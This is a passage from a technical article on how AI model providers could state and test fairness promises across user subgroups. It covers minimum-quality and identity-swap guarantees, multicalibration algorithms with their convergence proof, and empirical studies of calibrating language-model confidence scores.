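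Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down". Standard methods for fair machine learning equalize some measure across groups while keeping overall accuracy as high as possible. According to the paper, they tend to do this partly by improving results for the worse-off group and partly by worsening them for the better-off group. In the extreme case, as Eloundou and colleagues remark, a chatbot that never responds has no name bias. The objection is only to losses that help no one. If a provider moved some of its testers from English to Hausa, results might get slightly worse for English speakers but better for Hausa speakers, and someone could defend that trade. Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider philosophical and legal defenses of levelling down, and conclude that these rarely apply in practice. Their case seems especially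 strong for assistants, because a correct answer about a medicine is worth having whatever other users get.

Equal quality is also hard to promise when some groups ask harder questions than others. Doctors probably ask harder medical questions than other people, so an assistant may be less accurate for doctors without serving them badly. The more subgroups a promise covers, the more of these differences there will be. Rothblum and Yona (2021) note in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* that equality across a rich collection of groups may require trivial predictions, or deliberately worse ones for some groups.

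### A minimum

A provider can avoid rewarding levelling down by promising a minimum τ for every subgroup:

m(G) ≥ τ.

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend constraints of this kind, which they call "levelling up". Making responses worse for one group never helps meet a minimum for another. A high minimum also limits the gaps between subgroups, because no score can exceed 100 percent. If every subgroup reaches 90 percent, no two can be more than 10 points apart.

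A low minimum leaves room for large gaps. With τ at 70 percent, a provider could score 99 percent for one subgroup and 70 percent for another. The worst-served subgroup limits how high the provider can set τ, and for some subgroups no provider can yet promise a high minimum. In the test of everyday knowledge described earlier, no model scored above 33 percent in Ekpeye. A provider that included Ekpeye speakers would have to set τ close to the score expected from guessing, so it would be tempted to leave them out.

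### No avoidable loss

A promise can also adapt to what is achievable for each subgroup. Rothblum and Yona introduced this idea as multi-group agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means that the definition does not assume that any available model is perfect. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, write it as

L(f | g) ≤ min L(h | g) + ε for every group function g in the collection,

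where the minimum is over all models h in a reference class H. L(f | g) is the average loss of the assistant f on cases inside the subgroup. If the loss is 1 minus the quality score, the formula means that the assistant comes within ε of the best reference model on every subgroup, even if a different model is best on each.

Suppose one reference model scores 90 percent for non-native speakers and 75 for people over 70, and another scores 75 and 90. With a tolerance of 5 points, neither model meets the promised standard, so the provider needs a system outside the reference class. If the groups did not overlap, the provider could send each request to the model that scores better for the user's group. But a non-native speaker over 70 belongs to both groups, so the rules for the two groups conflict. Tosh and Hsu show that an ordered list of rules can resolve such conflicts, and a later section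 covers how to train one.

When quality is a simple average, a provider can in principle keep the promise to every subgroup at once. An assistant that gave the best possible response to every request would match or beat every reference model on every subgroup, because a subgroup's average depends only on the scores of its own requests. Some other measures lack this property. Rothblum and Yona cite a result by Blum and Lykouris in which the loss is the average of a false positive rate and a false negative rate, and no model can keep the promise. A measure of refusals has the same form if it averages the share of safe requests that the assistant refuses and the share of harmful requests that it answers. The weight of one false refusal then depends on how many safe requests the subgroup sends. For a borderline request that belongs to two subgroups, answering can therefore give the better score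 on one subgroup while refusing gives the better score on the other.

The definition also assumes that a rule can identify a subgroup from the model's input. An assistant's input often doesn't show whether a user has a degree, for example. When it doesn't, the response that is best for users in general may not be best for the subgroup, and a reference model that happens to suit the subgroup could serve it better than the assistant does.

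The main weakness is that the models in the reference class may all perform badly. No model in the same test scored above 37 percent in Idoma, so an assistant that scored 37 percent would keep the promise to Idoma speakers even if the reference class contained every model tested. Rothblum and Yona warn that a provider could exploit this by choosing only reference models that are bad for a certain group, or by deleting the data that would identify the group. Small subgroups may also get a looser promise, because Tosh and Hsu allow a larger tolerance for groups with fewer training examples.

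### The same quality after an identity swap

A provider could instead promise that quality doesn't depend on who is asking. Let q(c, a) be the average quality score of responses to request c when the identity cue indicates identity a. The promise is

|E[q(c, a)] − E[q(c, a′)]| ≤ ε for any two identities a and a′,

where E averages over the same requests for both. OpenAI's study of names tested quality in this way.

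Like that study, the promise does not cover differences in how groups write or what they ask. Suppose an assistant correctly answers 95 percent of tax questions about ordinary salaries and 60 percent of those about seasonal farm work, whoever asks. Swapping the user's identity does not change the assistant's accuracy, so the provider has kept its promise. But if seasonal work accounts for 10 percent of the tax questions from people born in the country and 60 percent of those from recent immigrants, the first group gets correct answers 91.5 percent of the time and the second 74 percent.

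Averages can hide differences here too, for example if men get better business advice and women get better health advice. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, give a stricter version that applies to a single request:

p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′) for every h.

Here x and x′ are two versions of a prompt that differ only in the identity they express, and Y is the response. H(Y) is the response's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Names and pronouns may change, but everything in H(Y) should be equally likely under both versions. Nobody has a general procedure for extracting H(Y) from free text, so Demir and colleagues instead use a quality score from a reward model, a model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

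The tolerance cannot be zero, because models react to almost any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed 14.1 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They recommend comparing every identity swap with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. When they applied this check to an earlier medical study that had reported effects of gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Even when the comparison shows that identity isn't the cause, the changed answers can still do harm, because a model that changes one answer in seven after a rewording is unreliable for everyone.

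Some methods offer guarantees for individual tokens (words or parts of words). *COFT* (2026) describes a way of generating text with statistical guarantees about how stable each token is when the prompt's identity terms are masked. It cautions that such guarantees do not make a model fully immune to bias. One reason for caution is that similar tokens can still lead to different responses. Demir and colleagues trained a model to predict similar next tokens for both versions of a prompt. It did well on tests with fixed answer options, but its longer responses to the two versions began alike and then diverged.

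### Honest confidence

The least demanding promise concerns what the assistant reports about its own reliability. In the notation used earlier for calibration, the provider promises that

|E[y | p(x) = v, g(x) = 1] − v| ≤ ε

for every confidence score v and every group function g. This is multicalibration, which the next section explains. An assistant that answers 37 percent of questions correctly in Idoma, and gives each answer a confidence score of 0.37, keeps this promise perfectly. Idoma speakers would know not to rely on it, which is useful, but they would still lack a good assistant.

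### When answers should differ

A child and an immunologist who ask how vaccines work need different explanations. The promises of equal quality, a minimum level of quality and no avoidable loss allow for this if the grader judges how well a response suits the person who asked. The strict form of the identity-swap promise doesn't allow for it, so a provider has to decide which requests that promise covers.

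Some differences between groups are matters of fact. The US military draft has applied only to men, so a young man and a young woman who ask whether it applies to them should get different answers. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating all groups alike. They separate factual questions from those that depend on values. Under US law, a shop that bans headwear may turn away a job applicant over a baseball cap but generally has to accommodate a hijab, and an answer key can record that difference. Whether employers should make a special effort to recruit Black management analysts depends on values, which the provider would have to state.

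Models may also treat groups the same when a difference is justified. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models do this because equal treatment is the simpler rule. They asked ten models to decide whether group membership should matter before answering. Of five methods, this one recognized justified differences best in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. That score covers only cases where the test's designers thought a difference was justified, so a model that treated groups differently too often could also score well.

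Demir and colleagues sorted their pairs of prompts into those that should get the same response, those where the response has to depend on identity, and those where either is acceptable. Anyone who labeled a pair as dependent had to name the specific content that should differ. This is a good rule for a provider too, because it excludes vague appeals to what a group is like. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are contestable value judgments, and decided not to release their grading rubrics to avoid presenting them as the truth.

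For children and specialists, a provider could reasonably let vocabulary, length and examples vary while keeping the facts and warnings the same. That would have ruled out the worst results in the study of invented biographies. But it does not settle every case, because a child who asks how much medicine to take should hear that a parent must decide, while a nurse may need the exact dose. The grader needs separate instructions for such users, which become part of the promise.

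### What has to be fixed before a test

No one can test any of these promises until the provider has fixed the distribution of requests, the grader, the subgroups, the model version, the tolerance and the permitted chance of error. If the provider leaves any of these open, the result can depend on choices made later.

An honest auditor could pass or fail the same model depending only on which kinds of request they tested. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) had one small model write about men and women who were Christian or Muslim, and counted how often stereotyped words appeared, with a limit of 5 percent. The rate exceeded the limit for all four combinations of gender and religion when the model continued a story, but stayed within it for all four when the model wrote a personnel memo.

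The grader must not favor one group. Demir and colleagues found that a reward model gave the same text a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man than when it mentioned a Black person or a woman. The grading rules also have to cover refusals. Vladimirova and colleagues point out that many audits discard refusals as missing data, which would hide a higher refusal rate for one group.

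Specifying the subgroups means listing the traits and combinations and stating how the tester will identify their members. Specifying the version means naming the whole system that users reach, including its hidden instructions and safety filters, since a change to a filter can alter refusals even if the underlying model stays the same. If the provider promises a minimum, the tolerance is how far a subgroup may fall below it, rather than a gap. The promise must also allow some chance of error because any audit uses a sample, and a bad assistant can pass by luck.

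Here is a complete minimum promise for an imaginary assistant called Heron:

> This promise covers Heron 3.1, as it runs in the public app with its standard instructions and filters, from March 1 to May 31. It applies to health questions that adults in Britain send in English, if they have agreed to take part in audits. Users report three traits in a survey: whether English is their first language, whether they have a degree, and whether they are over 65. Each trait and each combination of traits defines a subgroup. In every subgroup, at least 85 percent of responses will be acceptable, with a tolerance of 3 points. Two doctors, who do not see the survey, grade each response with a published rubric, and a third settles disagreements. A false refusal counts as unacceptable. An outside auditor will draw 1,000 questions at random from each of the eight full combinations of traits, with no more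 than one question per user. Heron passes if at least 850 of the 1,000 responses for each combination are acceptable. If the true rate in any subgroup is below 82 percent, Heron has less than a 1 percent chance of passing.

The three traits define 27 subgroups, including the one that contains everybody, but the auditor needs to sample only the eight full combinations. Every broader subgroup is a mixture of these, so its average can't be lower than the lowest of theirs. The provider also needs some margin. An assistant whose true acceptability rate was 88 percent in all eight combinations would pass the audit about 98 percent of the time, but one at exactly 85 percent would almost certainly fall short in at least one combination.

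### The argument that fair language models are impossible

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no general-purpose language model can be fair in the rigorous sense that researchers developed for narrower systems. A system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend usually serves one jurisdiction, so its developers can test it on that jurisdiction's population, but a general-purpose model has no single population to test on. The paper cites a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair on every distribution of data it might be applied to.

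The requirements also conflict between tasks. A lender may have to ignore gender, but someone drafting an email about a conflict at work may need the model to understand gender, and sex and pregnancy can be essential to medical advice. Removing such information for one task could therefore make the model worse at another. Hiding sensitive traits from the model doesn't work because models can infer a writer's age, location and gender from ordinary text. Anthis and colleagues consider identity swaps a poor substitute, because people from different groups would realistically differ in more than the words a tester changes. Two models can also each meet a fairness standard while a system that combines them fails it.

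These arguments are strong against a promise to be fair to everyone at everything, but much weaker against the Heron promise. That promise covers a specific population and task, so it doesn't require fairness on every distribution. It sets a minimum for response quality and lets the model take sex or pregnancy into account where they matter. The auditor tests the whole system that users reach, so the promise doesn't depend on whether fair components make a fair system. This reply is compatible with the position of Anthis and colleagues, who recommend evaluations for specific contexts and acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that new frameworks might avoid the problems.

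Researchers already test properties this narrow. *Lumos* (2025) describes a system for certifying language models. In one example, a program randomly generates multiple-choice questions from a medical database, asking which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for people with another. 1,000 questions are enough to estimate the model's accuracy with 95 percent confidence.

The objection still applies to the idea that narrow promises could add up to a general one. Heron's promise does not cover legal questions, questions in Polish or anything asked in June, and each further population, task or trait multiplies the number of promises to write and test. The provider also chooses which promises to publish, and has a strong incentive to pick those it expects to keep.

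## What do multiaccuracy and multicalibration guarantee?

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration are guarantees about confidence scores. Multiaccuracy means that the scores are right on average within every subgroup of a chosen collection. Multicalibration is stricter. It requires that responses with a score of 0.8 are correct 80 percent of the time in every subgroup, and likewise for every other score. A provider can achieve either by correcting the scores afterwards, without retraining the assistant. This makes the guarantees easier to achieve, but it does not improve the responses themselves.

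Both ideas come from research on predictions about people. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bank that predicts who will repay a mortgage. If few members of a poor community repay, the bank may give them all the same low score. That score can be calibrated for the community as a whole, but members who would have repaid don't get a loan. The paper proposes requiring calibration in every subgroup that a simple rule can pick out from the data, such as any combination of four traits. It calls this multicalibration. It also defines a weaker condition, which *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) developed under the name multiaccuracy.

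### The two definitions

Let X be a case, meaning a request together with whatever the system knows about the user. Let f(X) be the confidence score of the response, and let Y be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. The error of the score is f(X) − Y, so a score of 0.8 has an error of −0.2 if the response is correct and 0.8 if it is wrong. Multiaccuracy requires that

|E[g(X)(f(X) − Y)]| ≤ ε for every group function g in the collection.

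Multiplying by g(X) keeps the errors of cases inside the subgroup and replaces all others with zero. Multicalibration applies the same test separately at each score v:

|E[g(X)(f(X) − Y) | f(X) = v]| ≤ ε for every g in the collection and every score v.

Suppose half of an assistant's responses to non-native speakers are correct, and nothing in the requests shows which half. If a system gives a random half of these responses a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0, the average score is 0.5. This matches the fraction of responses that are correct, so the scores are multiaccurate for this subgroup. But only half of the responses with a score of 1 are correct, so the scores are not multicalibrated. Multicalibrated scores are always multiaccurate, because errors that average out at every score also average out overall.

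Both guarantees apply only to the subgroups in the collection. In the earlier example with four cells, a constant score of 0.8 for every response is multicalibrated if the collection contains only the single-trait groups, but it isn't even multiaccurate if the collection also includes the four combinations.

The formulas above average over all users, so they can allow large errors in small subgroups. If the scores are 0.3 too high for a subgroup with 2 percent of users, the multiaccuracy formula gives 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues average only over the subgroup's own cases, as the promise of honest confidence in the previous section does, which gives 0.3. But they cover only subgroups above a minimum size and let the condition fail for a small share of each. Researchers use both conventions, so a claim of multicalibration "to within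 0.01" means little unless the provider states which one it used.

Both guarantees also take the grades as given. If a grader wrongly marks down correct answers written in a certain dialect, multicalibrated scores will reproduce that mistake. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues name unfair data as the most important problem that multicalibration does not address.

### Correcting the scores

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs a sample of graded responses. It can begin with a model's existing scores or with a score of 0.5 for every case. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into narrow levels, such as tenths, and then repeats these steps:

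1. For each subgroup and score level, compare the average score with the share of responses that were correct.
2. Choose a subgroup and level where the two differ by more than the tolerance. The original algorithm takes any such pair, but picking the one with the largest difference also works.
3. Add the difference to every score in that subgroup and level, and cut off the results at 0 and 1.
4. Go back to the first step, and stop when no difference exceeds the tolerance.

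To get multiaccuracy instead, one can leave out the levels and correct whole subgroups.

The algorithm has to repeat its corrections because subgroups overlap. Raising the scores of non-native speakers may make the scores of people over 70 too high, since some people belong to both groups. Lowering the scores of people over 70 then changes the non-native speakers' scores again. This process does eventually end, and the proof is short.

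The proof tracks the squared error, which is the average of (Y − f(X))². Suppose the scores in one subgroup and level are too low by d on average. Adding d to each of them changes a case's squared error to

(Y − f(X) − d)² = (Y − f(X))² − 2d(Y − f(X)) + d².

The average of Y − f(X) in this set of cases is d. The middle term therefore averages −2d², so the squared error in the set falls by 2d² − d² = d². If the set contains a share s of all cases, the overall squared error falls by s × d². The same calculation works when the scores are too high and d is negative. Cutting off scores at 0 and 1 can only bring them closer to Y.

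The number of corrections is limited because each one lowers the squared error, which can't fall below zero. If every score starts at 0.5, the squared error starts at 0.25. If each correction involves a difference of at least 0.05 and at least 1 percent of cases, it lowers the squared error by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections. A related algorithm for multiaccuracy, used by Kim and colleagues, stopped after 5, 7 and 50 rounds in three experiments.

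For the general limit on the number of corrections, let λ be the width of a level and γ the share of cases in the smallest subgroup. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues skip any level that contains less than a share ελ of a subgroup, so every correction affects at least a share ελγ of all cases. The number of corrections is then at most proportional to 1/(ε³λγ). Halving the tolerance ε can multiply this limit by eight. Adding subgroups no smaller than the smallest one makes each search longer but doesn't raise the limit.

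Correction also adds very little squared error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any set of scores can be made multicalibrated with an increase in squared error of less than 6ε, and large corrections reduce the error. But correction makes the system more complicated. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) explains that the corrections have to be stored as a list and applied in order to each new case. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes the repeated rounding to levels as part of the challenge of making such corrections useful.

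### A correction that leaves the quality gap in place

Suppose an assistant serves two groups of equal size. It answers 95 percent of group A's requests correctly and 75 percent of group B's, and gives every response a confidence score of 0.85. Since 85 percent of all responses are correct, the scores are calibrated overall. But they are 0.10 too low for group A and 0.10 too high for group B.

The algorithm raises group A's scores to 0.95 and then lowers group B's to 0.75. Each correction applies to half the cases, so each lowers the squared error by 0.5 × 0.10² = 0.005, from 0.1275 to 0.1225 and then to 0.1175. The scores are then multicalibrated for both groups, so the algorithm stops. Some squared error remains because right and wrong answers in the same group still get the same score.

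The assistant's answers and the 20-point gap in quality haven't changed, but users can now see the gap. Suppose someone in group B double-checks any answer with more than a 20 percent chance of being wrong. They would have trusted an answer with a score of 0.85, but will check one with a score of 0.75. The extra checking prevents some mistakes, but it takes time, and people in group A don't have to do it. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) warns that a well-calibrated system is not necessarily accurate or fair.

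Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a weather example to defend calibrated scores that differ between groups. A forecaster gives city A an 80 percent chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20 percent chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that her city's sunny days were just as sunny as B's but were given a much higher chance of rain. The researchers reply that nobody could have picked out those days in advance, and that the chance of rain really did differ between the cities. This is a good defense of the forecaster, who has no control over the rain, but a weaker one of an assistant's provider, who is responsible for the answers as well as the scores.

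Correction can improve accuracy when the score determines the answer. Kim and colleagues corrected a system that estimates the probability that a face belongs to a woman, so moving a score across 0.5 changes the system's answer. On a small set of photos balanced by gender and skin color, the error rate for dark-skinned women fell from 39.8 to 12.5 percent, and the overall rate fell from 9.9 to 3.9 percent. The algorithm received no labels for skin color, but the compressed photos it used still contained information about skin color. Its first round mainly found errors on women of any color, and its second found errors on dark-skinned women. The error rate for dark-skinned men rose from 1.0 to 2.9 percent. Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" guarantee, but it is loose because it allows a group's error rate to triple and then rise by a further margin.

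An assistant's confidence score is different because it describes a response that already exists, so lowering the score from 0.85 to 0.75 doesn't change the response.

### Finding the worst subgroup

The algorithm has to find subgroups with inaccurate scores. This is easy for the 27 subgroups in the Heron example, but 50 yes/no traits define 3⁵⁰ subgroups, or about 7 × 10²³, far too many to check one by one.

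A shortcut is to treat the search as a prediction problem. If the scores are too high for some subgroup, a rule based on membership in it helps predict the errors. A learning algorithm may be able to find such a rule without trying every one. Computer scientists call this task weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" again means that no rule has to be perfect, and "weak" means that the learner doesn't have to find the best one. If some rule in the class is right about a yes/no label noticeably more than half the time, the learner only has to find a rule that is also right more than half the time, perhaps by a smaller margin.

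Kearns and colleagues proved that finding unfairly treated subgroups is essentially equivalent to weak agnostic learning. Their proof covers differences in approval rates and false positive rates, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved a similar result for multicalibration. A good learner can find the subgroups, as just described, and a method that could always find such subgroups could also solve the learning problem. This is because any set of yes/no labels can be treated as the decisions of a system that approves exactly the cases labeled yes. If a subgroup has an unusually high or low approval rate, then knowing whether a case belongs to it helps predict the label.

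That is a problem because, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always solve weak agnostic learning in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). This is true even when the subgroups are simple combinations of traits.

Checking only the simpler combinations of traits can miss gaps in quality. In Kearns and colleagues' example of race and gender, checks on single traits found nothing, and the same can happen with more traits. Suppose there are ten yes/no traits, with every combination equally common, and an assistant gives bad answers to users who have an odd number of them. Any subgroup defined by fewer than ten traits contains as many users with an odd number as with an even number, so its accuracy equals the overall average. Of the 59,049 subgroups, only the 1,024 that specify all ten traits show a gap. A real assistant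 is unlikely to follow such a neat pattern, but milder versions do arise by accident. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a 2019 study in which common fairness methods often met their targets for single traits while substantially failing intersectional subgroups.

The hardness results concern the worst case, and ordinary machine-learning methods often succeed on problems that are hard in theory. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search community crime data, with subgroups defined by weighted combinations of 18 traits, and trained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across those subgroups. Theorists now often assume a good learning method is available and count how many times an algorithm has to call it, as *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) does.

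If such a search finds a subgroup with bad scores, anyone can confirm the problem on fresh data, but if it finds nothing, either the scores are fine or the search may have missed a bad subgroup. A provider that claims multicalibration for a huge collection of subgroups is therefore partly relying on the quality of its search.

### Whether correction is needed in practice

Ordinary training may already produce scores that are close to multicalibrated. Every correction lowers the squared error, so if no simple correction can lower a model's error, its scores need no further correction. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this idea in a proof that assumes an idealized form of training.

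Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether it holds in practice. They used five datasets in table form, such as census and mortgage records, and four made up of images or text. For each they chose between 10 and 20 overlapping subgroups, none smaller than 0.5 percent of the data. They ran the original algorithm and a newer one more than 40,000 times on the tables alone, with many different settings. They also tried isotonic regression, an older method that corrects everyone's scores with a single rising curve and ignores subgroups. These are some of the calibration errors in the worst subgroup, where 0.10 means, roughly, that scores are off by 10 percentage points:

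| Model and data | No correction | Original algorithm | Newer algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical visits | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Naive Bayes, medical visits | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0.078 |

Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method known for extreme scores, improved greatly with any correction. Neither algorithm made a statistically significant difference for the neural network on the same data. Hansen and colleagues conclude that simple neural networks gain nothing from multicalibration on data in tables, but they report an exception for mortgage records, where it reduced the worst error by 0.03 to 0.07. The original algorithm helped in five of the six experiments on images and text, and in some it at least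 halved the worst subgroup's error.

The algorithms also needed graded data that could otherwise have been used to train the model. In one experiment, the setting that gave the best calibration in the worst subgroup lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Many settings brought no improvement, and finding a good one could take hours.

Isotonic regression can do well without knowing about subgroups when a model is overconfident or underconfident in the same way for everyone, because one curve then fixes every subgroup. It would not help in the example of groups A and B, where every response has a score of 0.85 and any curve would move them all together. Its success in this study suggests that the models' scores already reflected most of the differences between subgroups. Other simple methods are less reliable. In a test on census data in *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), isotonic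 regression reduced a measure of subgroup miscalibration from 0.047 to 0.032, but Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, raised it to 0.41.

Engineers at Meta reached a more favorable conclusion about multicalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the company uses on hundreds of models. Users list the traits that matter, such as age and country, but don't have to define any subgroups. In each round, the method trains a series of small decision trees to correct the scores, using the traits and the current score as inputs. A branch of a tree can therefore pick out a subgroup at a certain score level, much like a step of the original algorithm. The corrected scores then become an input to the next round. The process stops when the error on separate data no longer falls, and if the first round doesn't help, the original scores stay unchanged.

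On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 56 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for isotonic regression and 1 percent for the original algorithm. Tax and colleagues present their results as contradicting Hansen and colleagues, but much of the disagreement may come from what each team tested. MCGrad started from the scores of logistic regression, a simple model that leaves a lot to correct. Some of its datasets had more than a million cases, while the largest tables in Hansen and colleagues' study had about 200,000. Tax and colleagues also measured the error on a very large set of automatically generated subgroups. On a short list of subgroups chosen in advance, MCGrad still reduced the error by 54 percent, but the original algorithm reduced it by 36 percent and another recent method by 51 percent. On the medical data, which both teams used, MCGrad reduced the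 error by only 3 percent.

In live tests on 27 models in Meta's products, the version with MCGrad beat the version with Platt scaling 24 times. On another 120 of Meta's models, MCGrad improved overall calibration in 86 percent of cases. These results show that the method is practical at scale, but they measure prediction quality for users as a whole, so they don't show how much it helped the worst-served subgroups.

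Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first and then measuring calibration in the worst subgroup. This is sensible whichever team is right, because it takes little effort and the measurement shows whether anything more is needed. Its weakness is that the worst subgroup may not be on the tester's list.

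## Do these guarantees carry over to generated text?

The definitions of multiaccuracy and multicalibration apply unchanged to generated text if someone can grade each response as acceptable or not. The practical difficulties are that a long answer can be partly right, the assistant needs an initial confidence score to correct, and requests seldom list the user's traits. Researchers have scored whole answers, scored or removed single claims, and adjusted the probabilities of individual words, each with some success in experiments. But the subgroups in those experiments were mostly topics, patterns of reasoning or the people a text describes, so the results provide little evidence about how well these methods work across groups of users.

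### A score for the whole answer

In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) treated each prompt and its answer as a single case. They assumed someone had already labeled a modest sample of answers good or bad. They left the meaning of "good" open, so the label could cover completeness or tone as well as truth.

The initial score came from asking the model whether its own answer was correct and allowing only "True" or "False" as a reply. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Such scores are often badly wrong, and the errors differ between kinds of question. A model's scores might be too high for academic citations and too low for state capitals, yet look fine on average.

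Prompts are only text, without the columns for age and income found in data on loan applicants, so the researchers had to create subgroups. One method sorts prompts into clusters with similar meanings. The other asks a language model yes/no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or requires high-school knowledge. The researchers also changed the correction algorithm from the previous section, because it tended to fit chance patterns in the sample when few cases shared a subgroup and a score level. Their version corrects larger sets of cases at once and stops when the error on separate data no longer falls.

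The tests covered four small models and six sets of questions. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the average squared error was 0.305 without correction, 0.252 with the original algorithm and 0.225 with the new one. Two simple methods that ignore subgroups reached 0.228 and 0.230, so ordinary calibration accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The new algorithm had the smallest calibration error in 10 of 16 topics, but a method that ignores subgroups was best in 4. On law questions, the typical error fell from about 36 percentage points to 9 with the new algorithm and to 10 with the better simple method.

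The paper also reports that "accuracy" on MMLU rose from 50 to 63 percent, but the answers themselves didn't change. Accuracy here is the share of answers correctly classified as right or wrong based on whether their scores were above 0.5.

Detommaso and colleagues note that subgroups could also be defined using information about the user, if the system has it when it answers, but they did not test this. Calibrating by topic is no substitute for calibrating by user group, because scores that are right on average for medical questions can still be too low for native speakers and too high for everyone else.

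*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) reports a real case of errors canceling out in this way, though between patterns of reasoning instead of groups of users. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers had a second model answer ten yes/no questions about this reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, seriously considers two different answers or corrects an earlier claim. Each question defines a subgroup of responses, and the subgroups overlap.

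They studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and first calibrated its scores by topic. Among computer-security answers with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, the average score was 76.1 percent and 74.7 percent of the answers were correct, so the scores looked well calibrated. But when the model's reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, only 50.0 percent were correct, compared with 90.6 percent of the other 53 answers. The average scores of the two sets were almost identical. The sample has fewer than 100 answers, but a 40-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

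Adding the reasoning subgroups to the topics lowered the Brier error (the average squared error) by 4.5 to 15.0 percent on four tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the error was 0.359 without correction, 0.184 with ordinary calibration, 0.163 with topics and 0.139 with topics and reasoning. The method only needs the written reasoning to help predict when the scores are wrong, and doesn't assume that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

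A lower average error doesn't ensure better scores for the worst-served subgroup. In one experiment, the model judged whether stored responses were unsafe. Adding 15 questions about its reasoning lowered the overall squared error from 0.107 to 0.102, but the calibration error in the worst topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106. The rise could be chance, since both calibration errors are uncertain by about 0.02. Subgroups based on the model's reasoning also can't fully replace the subgroups a provider cares about. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the error in the worst topic was about 44 percentage points when the correction used only reasoning and 30 when it used only topics.

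The corrections also depend on the questions used to fit them. Qwen3-8B answers 21 percent of PopQA questions correctly and 83 percent of MMLU questions. When Fedorova and colleagues fitted a correction on PopQA and applied it to MMLU, the squared error was 0.269, worse than the 0.233 with no correction. In the other 11 pairings, corrections that used topics and reasoning were better than none when fitted on a different test, but always worse than corrections fitted on the same test. A provider that collects its graded sample mostly from one population of users runs a similar risk when it applies the corrected scores to another.

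### Scores for single claims

A single score for a long answer doesn't tell the reader which parts to doubt. Liu and Wu (2024) gave each claim its own score in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*. Two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, wrote biographies of 8,541 people whose names came from a collection of real Google searches and related Wikipedia articles. A language model then split each biography into claims and judged whether they were true.

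For one of their initial scores, the model writes the person's biography several more times, and a claim's score is the share of those versions that contain it. A model that has learned someone's birthplace will probably repeat it, while an invented birthplace is more likely to change.

The researchers formed 77 subgroups from facts in Wikidata, a public database. The traits included sex or gender, region of nationality, whether the person played professional sport, whether they had an entry in the film database IMDb, and how many facts Wikidata listed about them, which is a rough measure of fame. Each single trait and each pair of traits defined a subgroup. These are the squared calibration errors for Llama 2 with the repetition score. The figures in brackets are their square roots, which give the typical error in percentage points:

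| Correction | All claims | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3229 (57) | 0.4234 (65) |
| Binning, ignoring subgroups | 0.0088 (9) | 0.0771 (28) |
| Binning, with subgroups | 0.0004 (2) | 0.0148 (12) |
| Platt scaling, ignoring subgroups | 0.00022 (1.5) | 0.0579 (24) |
| Platt scaling, with subgroups | 0.00015 (1.2) | 0.0063 (8) |

Binning shifts all scores at the same level by the same amount, and the version with subgroups is the algorithm from the previous section. Platt scaling looks almost perfect over all claims, but its squared error is about 263 times larger in the worst subgroup. Squaring exaggerates the contrast; in percentage points, the worst subgroup's error is about 16 times the overall error. Someone who checked only the overall figure would not see that scores in this subgroup are typically off by 24 points, which makes them close to useless.

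Including the subgroups reduced the worst error from 24 points to 8. It also slightly improved calibration over all claims, so here the correction helped a few people without reducing accuracy for most.

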